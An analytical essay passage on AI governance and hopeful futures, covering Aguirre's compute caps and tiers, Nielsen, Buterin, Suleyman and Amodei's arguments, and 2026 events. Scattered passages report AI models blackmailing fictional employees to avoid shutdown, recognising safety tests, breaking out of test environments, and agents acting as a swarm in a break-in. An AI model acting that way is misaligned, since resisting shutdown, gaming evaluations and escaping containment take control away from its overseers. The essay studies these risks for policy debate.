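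Yudkowsky and Soares hope people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, but that implies a very long wait. If the method were to select or edit embryos, a child conceived in 2030 would only be starting a career in alignment research in 2055, at age 25. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it nearly well enough. Many people would also object to the biotechnology. Cappelen and colleagues cite the taboo on human cloning as a precedent for banning AI, but the same taboo could hinder this plan. Campaigners who rely on the plan should tell the public that they may be asking for a ban lasting a generation or more.

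## Keep the Future Human: a hopeful future without superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people could still have most of what they hope to get from AI during a ban that may last a generation. If he is right, such a ban would be easier to accept. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence. He posted a first version of the essay in November 2023 and the present one in March 2025. It sets out a plan to stop AGI and superintelligence and describes what people should build instead.

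### Where three properties meet

Aguirre thinks AI becomes far more dangerous when one system combines strong intelligence, generality and autonomy, which he defines in the essay's *Appendixes*. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. It has strong generality if it can do many kinds of task, including ones its makers never specifically trained it for. It has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions without much human supervision, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

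AlphaFold is strong in intelligence but very narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was general, but Aguirre counts it as weak in autonomy and intelligence. A system with all three could do a person's whole job, so it could replace people instead of helping them. Aguirre calls everything short of that combination "tool AI". He compares tool AI, which can still be dangerous, to a chainsaw, and a system with all three to a pet tiger.

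*Keep the Future Human* proposes regulating AI in five tiers. Several of them require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
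| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, alignment with human values, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Anything above the computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### Closing the gates

Aguirre describes these restrictions as closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that companies report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or 10¹⁸ operations per second when running. Governments would forbid anything above 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ per second. The cap on total operations was higher than any AI system had reached when he wrote. The per-second cap limits how fast a connected system can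 run, and by his rough conversion it equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Governments could enforce the caps through the chips. A chip can contain a secret key that lets a regulator confirm the chip's location, restrict which other chips it connects to, and license it for a fixed amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops working until the regulator renews the licence. Because few companies make these chips, inspectors would not need to search every office and home.

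For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. Companies that built systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and a victim could recover the money from any company involved. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Companies could avoid these rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, which would give them a reason to build tools.

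In Aguirre's example of how the gates might close, the US government first asks companies to pause training runs above the cap. It then negotiates with China and others to create an international agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. The US would also warn other countries that it might lift the pause if none of them joined, which would resume the race he wants to end.

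### A vision with no superintelligence to align

In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre writes that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. Biologists and doctors would still get much better tools. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so some of the most useful science can be done with far less computing than the cap allows. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that language models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody trained a bigger one.

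Aguirre also expects ordinary workers to do better. He cites economic models in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it can do nearly everything. If automation stopped before that point, people would keep their wages and get much of the gain from higher productivity. He would still want some form of basic income, because many workers would lose their jobs anyway. He imagines AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, and systems that help large groups of people understand one another and settle disputes.

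What he gives up is speed. Immortality and a cure for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

*Keep the Future Human* shows how a person can be hopeful without knowing that superintelligence will go well. Aguirre's future doesn't contain a superintelligence, so someone who gives alignment a 1% chance can believe in it as easily as someone who gives it 90%. Unlike a conditional prohibition alone, it gives people something to look forward to while the ban lasts.

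The vision still depends on governments closing the gates, companies keeping tools from turning into agents, and society coping with the tools. Even if each of these is likely, all three together may not be. Aguirre acknowledges some of this uncertainty. When asked whether people could manage powerful tools, he answers with a "clear...maybe".

He also doesn't rule out AGI forever. People might later build a controllable form of it, or even decide to let machines run the world, but he wants them to have much better science and a worldwide discussion first. Alignment would matter again then.

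### Superintelligence or stagnation?

Bostrom's starkest calculation compares launching superintelligence with continuing to live as people do today. One objection, based on Aguirre's vision, is that this is a false choice, because medicine can improve a great deal without superintelligence. Similarly, a sick person deciding whether to have a dangerous operation would want to know if a safer drug was on the way.

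The objection also changes the calculation of when to launch superintelligence. In the simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, if 1% of people die each year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 9%. If tool AI halved the death rate, they should wait until the risk fell to about 5%.

Aguirre overstates his case, though, when he writes that if people wait, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If tools took ten years longer than superintelligence to defeat ageing, more than 600 million people could die too soon to benefit. Counting only deaths among people alive today, that delay would be worth it only if the gates reduced extinction risk by more than seven and a half percentage points. If future generations also count, a smaller reduction could be enough.

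It is also unknown whether tool AI could ever defeat ageing. The false-choice objection is strong against anyone who assumes that medicine won't advance without superintelligence, but it doesn't show that tool AI would eventually deliver everything superintelligence could.

### Can a tool stay a tool?

An AI system that only answers questions can become an agent without further training. A short program can prompt the system for the next action, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. If the answers are good enough, the combination can run a business or break into a computer. Aguirre admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what action to take, but users would often find such a system less helpful.

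Companies also have strong reasons to sell agents. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work "better", at least in the short run, when they can act for themselves. For example, an assistant that books a flight is more convenient than one that explains how to book it.

The best reply is that laws can change what is profitable. A company might sell a slower, supervised product if an autonomous one exposed it to unlimited claims and its executives to prison. Aguirre's definition of a passive system also requires the system to stay passive after modest modification, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by leaving its customers to write the short program.

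But liability can't deter a company from harms that nobody would survive to sue over, and no company can pay more than it owns, so Aguirre also wants licences and court orders to stop dangerous work. Timing is a bigger problem. If governments had adopted his rules in March 2025, they would mostly have prevented products that didn't exist yet. By August 2026, AI systems were already doing part of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. These systems look like tier 3, so regulators would now have to take them away from companies or demand guarantees that nobody knows how to give.

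### Computing limits after Kaplan's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken the case for Aguirre's main barrier. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was about how AI companies could agree to slow down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Those models would have used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's cap allowed.

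Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if nothing restricted the speed of its internal research. If he is right, a cap of 10²⁷ would not stop any company from doing so.

The figures also show a weakness in the liability rules. Aguirre would let companies avoid strict liability if their models used less than some amount of computing, at least ten times below the cap. If regulators set that line at 10²⁶, a company could release one of the most capable models in the world and qualify for the exemption by submitting credible estimates of its computing. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledges a similar gap in existing laws. He says that a threshold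 of 10²⁶ misses some powerful models, and that relying on it left July's Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which Aguirre wanted companies to start reporting.

Aguirre anticipates this problem. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or about tenfold every two and a half years. He writes that the cap might have to be lowered, or that governments might eventually need to regulate what systems can do rather than how much computing they use.

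Supporters of computing limits can reasonably answer that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. On the online forum LessWrong, a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most powerful models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, though his estimates are informed guesses.

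The two numbers may also measure different things. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the total for a model trained on another model's output includes the computing that went into that other model. A small model trained on a large model's output could therefore be much closer to his cap than its own training run suggests.

Better algorithms may also need large computers to be useful. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a large one. Under a cap, developers would get only part of that gain.

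The strongest answer is that Aguirre's cap is on the wrong quantity. Researchers use enormous amounts of computing to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Yet Aguirre's rules exclude trial models that people examine and discard, which is much of what an experiment is. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses a model in which

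software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a government cut research computing by 90%, progress would fall to about 35% of its former speed. But if AI also multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be about 26% faster than before the cut. A limit on research computing could therefore delay progress without stopping it for good.

Such a limit needs a definition of research that makes AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield propose one that deliberately includes some harmless work, because they think missing dangerous work would be worse. Aguirre's gates probably need a similar rule, along with a lower cap and direct tests of what models can do. These additions would make the gates harder to enforce than a single numerical limit.

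### What the proofs of 2026 suggest

AI systems settled many long-standing mathematical questions in 2026. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Ben Linford, 2026) describes one case, in which a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. Aguirre's supporters and critics can both cite such results.

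For a supporter, a proof is an ideal product of tool AI because mathematicians or a proof-checking program can inspect every step, so nobody has to trust the AI's motives or give it any power. Tool AI has produced knowledge that might have taken people decades to find, without superintelligence.

The proofs might even help strengthen the gates. Aguirre wants developers to prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties, such as that a person can shut it down. People could already do this for short programs when he wrote, and he hoped AI would extend it to much larger ones, which is now more realistic. However, a proof covers only what people manage to specify. They might prove that a program stops when it receives a signal, but not that the AI will never persuade the operator to leave it running.

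A critic can answer that these results didn't come from tools in Aguirre's sense. The quantum proof came from a model made by a company whose systems also do AI research, so the same general abilities may produce both mathematics and stronger AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research computing, AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration. He thinks this favours rules that restrict such computing.

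The critic has the stronger argument about where the line is. The proofs show that people can get great benefits before superintelligence, but those benefits come from systems at or beyond the point where Aguirre wanted to stop. The proofs are also weak evidence of how quickly tools would cure diseases, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas researchers have to test a drug on patients and wait for the results.

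Stopping now would still leave people with much better AI than Webb had in mind when he predicted decades of growth. This strengthens the case for living with existing systems, although it has become harder to justify calling them tools.

### Nielsen: an obedient superintelligence is still dangerous

So far, the danger discussed has mostly been an AI system that doesn't do what people want. Nielsen thinks this emphasis is a mistake. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that a fully obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas and tried to bring about the apocalypse. He is most concerned about how much power a system gives people, regardless of who uses it.

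His argument begins with the fact that knowledge that helps people often also helps them destroy things. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. There may be "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to kill a large part of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that accelerated science might find one much sooner than people would.

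An aligned system could refuse to help, but Nielsen doesn't expect every system to. Armies will want fewer restrictions, and people can remove safeguards from models they can download. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to modify an open model to give more help with dangerous pathogens.

Access matters because the risk of disaster grows with the number of people who have such a recipe. Suppose each person with the recipe has a one in 100 million chance of using it in a given year. If ten people have it, the chance of disaster is one in ten million a year. If a million people have it, it is about 1% a year, or roughly 40% over 50 years.

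Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make matters worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to behave, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product. ChatGPT's success brought in money and talent, which intensified the race. He hopes he is wrong, but he believes many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

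That is a lot to conclude from one example, since companies might have found another way to make chatbots popular. Someone could also object that a superintelligence aligned with humanity as a whole, not just its user, would protect people from recipes for ruin. Nielsen answers that other groups will build their own systems unless one organisation becomes powerful enough to stop them all, and few people would call a future with such an organisation good.

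His main point still holds despite these objections. A person can be confident in alignment without being confident that the future will be good. If they give alignment a 90% chance, and think people would then have only a 60% chance of avoiding ruinous misuse, their estimate for both is 54%.

The argument also counts against Aguirre's plan. A narrow, passive system that designs viruses is a tool by his definition, but it could be one of the most dangerous ever built. He accepts that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier, and he wants strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify. Even the plan to enhance human intelligence before building superintelligence is risky on Nielsen's account, because smarter people could also find recipes for ruin.

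### Buterin: build the defences first

Nielsen says he doesn't know what would solve this. He wants more people to strengthen institutions and defences outside the AI companies, and he mentions one approach called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration (the *d* can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic"). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as clean indoor air, rapid vaccines, secure software and better ways of checking information.

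People can start on this positive vision without settling how likely alignment is. Cleaner air would be useful even if nobody ever built superintelligence. Carrying out the vision would also reduce the danger that worries Nielsen, because a virus is less likely to be a recipe for ruin if the world can detect it early and stop it spreading.

Aguirre mentions d/acc approvingly, but the two plans differ on centralized control. Buterin distrusts any arrangement that concentrates power, while Aguirre's gates would give regulators control over the world's most important chips, though he suggests that several authorities could share the keys. Buterin has moved somewhat towards Aguirre's position. In 2025 he discussed temporarily cutting the world's available computing by 90% or more if people needed time to prepare.

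He had good reason to consider it, because defence can't always win. Nielsen warns of recipes that might be extremely hard to defend against, whatever defences people had already built. A misaligned superintelligence might also find a way round every defence people had thought of. So d/acc makes a slower approach to superintelligence safer, but it doesn't provide a way to judge when building superintelligence would be safe.

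### Does "humanist superintelligence" avoid superintelligence?

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, offered a more commercial version of the hopeful future, which he called "humanist superintelligence". He described very advanced systems that always serve people, tend to specialise in particular problems and have limited autonomy. His examples included expert medical diagnosis and help in developing cheap clean energy. He also wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how to control a system designed to keep getting smarter than humans.

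Much of what is called superintelligence here is tool AI. A system that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but can't do much else is too narrow to be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Aguirre would put it in one of his lower tiers.

It is less clear that Microsoft could get there by building only specialists. In 2025 the company reported that its experimental diagnostic system, which used general-purpose language models, had solved about 85% of a set of difficult medical cases. The system did best with OpenAI's o3. If better general models make better AI doctors, a company that wants the best AI doctor has a reason to want the most capable general model. A collection of specialists that covered most subjects and worked together could also amount to a superintelligence, even if each was limited on its own.

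"Humanist" describes whom the system should serve, but doesn't limit how capable or general it may become. Suleyman said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. That promise is meaningful, but Microsoft would decide when it applied, whereas Aguirre would give that decision to governments and an international agency. Suleyman's vision requires little confidence in alignment if Microsoft keeps its systems narrow and supervised, because it then avoids superintelligence. But if Microsoft builds a general system and relies on it to keep serving humanity, the company needs as much confidence in alignment as any other that builds superintelligence.

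## Anthropic and OpenAI: promising great benefits while warning of extinction

Anthropic and OpenAI are building the kind of general, autonomous systems that Aguirre wants governments to forbid. People at both companies expect these systems to bring enormous benefits, and some of them also think the systems could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both possibilities and about why his company should keep building.

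### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a world with "powerful AI". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That is somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

He guesses that such a system would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because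 experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

On this basis he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and to cure most mental illness. Lifespans might double to about 150 years, and cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer deaths have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, so his figure of 95% goes a little beyond the trend.

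Amodei is less confident about reducing poverty, because corrupt governments and distrustful patients can block effective measures. He calls growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario" and calculates that it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, incomes would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so they would approach China's level only near the end of that period.

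He is even more worried about government. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy, and fears that it will help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping advanced chips from their rivals.

He says Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits because market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people can change the size of the risks. He also thinks AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists, and he dislikes executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He wrote the essay because people need something to fight for as well as something to fear.

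All of this describes what might happen "if everything goes right". Amodei mentions misaligned AI but leaves it for a discussion of risks. Someone who gives alignment a 5% chance of success could therefore accept every forecast in the essay. For the same reason, the forecasts can't show that anyone should build powerful AI now.

Part of Amodei's reasoning counts against building AI much more capable than powerful AI. He thinks extra intelligence has diminishing returns because researchers still have to wait for experiments. If so, his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would deliver most of the promised medical advances, and a far more capable superintelligence would add little in the first decade. People who mainly want the cures would then have less reason to accept the extra danger.

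### Five dangers and a few years' lead

Fifteen months later, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagined that 50 million such geniuses had appeared in one country and asked what a national security adviser should fear. He gives five answers:

- The AI might have hostile goals of its own.
- Terrorists might use it to kill on a huge scale, most likely with biological weapons.
- A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
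- It might put masses of people out of work and concentrate wealth.
- The sheer speed of change might cause harm that nobody has foreseen.

Amodei has evidence from his own company for the first. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and models from the other leading developers often did the same. Another version of Claude could recognise some safety tests as tests, which makes good results on them less reassuring. Still, Amodei rejects the view that disaster can be shown on theoretical grounds to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, though he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% the year before, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

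In the same essay, he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does think a slight slowdown is possible if democracies deny chips to autocracies for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

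### The argument for building it anyway

Amodei gives his reasons for running an AI company in several essays, including *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Together, these reasons amount to an argument with five premises.

1. If careful companies stop, others will build powerful AI nearly as soon.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. A careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful, and this does more good than the extra competition does harm.
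4. The company will stay careful when caution costs it money or its lead.
5. Researchers can make powerful AI safe in the time available.

If all five are true, careful developers have good reason to be at the frontier. A company can accept this argument and still think the risk of catastrophe is high, because the argument depends on whether the company's presence lowers that risk.

Anthropic has close competitors. Bostrom puts the leading developer only a few months ahead, so a company that stopped alone would probably not delay powerful AI for long. It is much less clear what would happen if the leading companies stopped together, or if governments made them stop. Amodei says autocracies would continue developing it, but he also thinks export controls could hold them back for years. In that case, democracies could slow down for years without losing their lead. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who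 Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

Who builds a model plausibly matters, because the developer decides how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it when something looks wrong. But good intentions don't guarantee a different result. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as less severe than OpenAI's.

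Amodei's evidence that careful practices spread between companies comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The account is plausible, but Amodei has a strong interest in its being true, and he doesn't measure how much safer any company became.

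He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Suppose that without Anthropic, companies would eventually build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If competition from Anthropic brings the date forward by two years, the risk rises to about 25%. If Anthropic's example also makes everyone's systems a fifth safer, the risk falls back to about 20%, the same as without Anthropic. If the date comes forward by three years instead, the risk ends up slightly higher, at about 22%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but judging whether Anthropic has reduced the risk requires an estimate of the time lost as well as a list of good practices that rivals have adopted.

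It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic will stay careful. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. Even a company that is sincere about safety may find each sacrifice more expensive as the sums grow.

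Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that researchers can make powerful AI safe in time. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", but some of his employees are much less sure.

### How a race becomes inevitable

The belief that others will build powerful AI anyway can be self-fulfilling. Two companies might each prefer to slow down if the other did, but would rather race than fall behind. If both expect a race, they race, and each can honestly say that the other left it no choice. With the same preferences, they would slow down if each expected the other to do so and could check that it did.

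Anthropic and OpenAI each expect that others will build advanced AI if they don't, partly because the other is building it. Every time one of them releases a much better model, the other has more reason to hurry, investors have more reason to fund both, and the claim that AI is coming anyway looks better supported. So when either company cites the race as a fact, it is partly citing its own behaviour. The claim may still be true, since a company that helped start a race may be unable to end it alone. But because it contributes to the race, a company with this excuse should be trying hard to get an agreement under which everyone could slow down.

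Executives often make technological progress sound inevitable when they promise a wonderful future. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven people who run or finance AI companies, and labelled sentences by the attitudes they expressed. He found both the promise of a much better or even utopian world and the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress in ten of the texts. In his reading of an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, the promise of shared prosperity makes readers receptive to the idea that large-scale AI development is good. Such a promise can be used to justify investment in AI without arguing for any particular investment.

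Pérez-Urbina also found large differences between authors. He classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because Amodei balances his utopian hopes with doubts about technology and proposals that don't depend on it. Of all the texts he studied, a 2023 text by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy was the most critical of faith in technology, and two by the investor Marc Andreessen were the least critical.

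The scores need careful interpretation because each text gains points for sentences that express trust in technology and loses points for sentences that question it. An executive who answers a worry about AI with a technical remedy gains points for excessive trust in technology. Alignment research is a technical remedy, so someone who called for much more of it would score as more of a believer in technology's supremacy, even if they wanted to halt everything else until it succeeded.

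Studying texts also can't show whether the promises are accurate or sincere, or whether they led anyone to invest. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claims about effects on audiences. Measuring those effects would require experiments on readers or records of what investors did after reading.

### Häggström's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Häggström, who criticized Bostrom over consent, thinks Amodei is also arguing for reckless speed. He praises Amodei for speaking openly about the risks but accuses him of caricaturing the people Amodei calls "doomers". Amodei complains that their language resembles religion or science fiction, and Häggström asks how anyone could discuss a plan to build a country of geniuses in a datacenter without sounding like science fiction.

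Häggström's more important objection is to how Amodei dismisses the theory that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek power. Amodei writes that people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. Häggström calls this an appeal to authority, and says that if lab work has shown Amodei why the theory fails, he should explain why.

Amodei does offer one such explanation. He says models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing, so they don't pursue a single goal with machine-like consistency. This is a real reason to doubt the simplest version of the theory, but it isn't very reassuring, because Amodei also says those motives could include the paranoid and violent ones found in fiction.

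Häggström also objects to the essay's closing lines, where he thinks Amodei casts himself as a hero leading humanity through its hardest years. He fears that such a man might launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. Claims about someone's character are hard to test, and Amodei had himself warned against AI leaders who see themselves as prophets. But the complaint about consent doesn't depend on Amodei's character, because a modest chief executive could impose the same risk on just as many people.

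Anthropic's best reply came from Amodei in November. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. If Anthropic's involvement improves those odds, leaving the field would expose people to more danger, also without their consent. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits.

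This reply is good if Anthropic lowers the total risk, which makes the calculation about lost years relevant again. But the company is still making that judgment on everyone else's behalf. Amodei has gone some way towards giving others a say by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and limits on how quickly AI may improve itself.

### "Gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", according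 to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon wrote that private companies should not make this decision alone, and that the solution might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

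The next day Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, like the survey answers on extinction. If he thought there was a 50% chance that someone would build superintelligence within the decade, and that all the danger came from it, his figure would imply a risk of more than 20% once it was built.

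Millions of people were startled to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss such numbers. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. Axios reports that many took Hubinger's reply either as a terrible blunder or as an attempt to advertise how powerful Anthropic's products were, weeks before the company sold shares. The advertising theory fits badly with Hubinger's statement that his employer didn't know how to make its future product safe. It also fits badly with Coxon's having left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

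Critics also pointed out that Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer and had never worked on alignment, and that a *Wall Street Journal* story quoting him appeared 18 minutes before his posts. Those are fair reasons not to treat him as an authority on the company, but they matter less because people who knew it better backed him up. Two more Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

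The companies' official responses were more guarded. Neither replied immediately to the Associated Press, and Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Then on 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### Amodei decides to slow down

The day before that interview, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he writes that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. In January he had called substantial slowing untenable. He gives two reasons for the new urgency: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

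His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from them, which was not true when people first called for a pause in 2023.

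Amodei and Coxon therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about the remedy. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Paddo concludes that the two men were only ever arguing about who should be in control. Control is a large part of their disagreement, but they also disagree about whether companies can slow down enough while continuing to compete. Embedded evaluators could tell the public that Anthropic had broken a promise, but the company would still decide whether to stop unless a law took that decision away.

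In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a weak safeguard because a company can go on believing that a safe method exists until someone proves otherwise, even if it hasn't found one. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan didn't meet the condition, and another five years without a plan wouldn't meet it either. A stronger promise would commit Anthropic to stop at a stated level of capability unless it could show by then that its methods worked.

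### OpenAI's proposed limits

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that at the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

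This has the form of a conditional vision. The good future remains the aim, but developers must meet a condition before each step towards it, and they won't reach that future if they never meet the condition. OpenAI's fallback is also clearer than Anthropic's, because a company without adequate safeguards would go no further, whether or not it still hoped to find some.

The limits need a measure, and Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

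perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of a half, a quarter and an eighth, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is appealing because companies can calculate it for any language model and it tends to fall as models become more capable in general.

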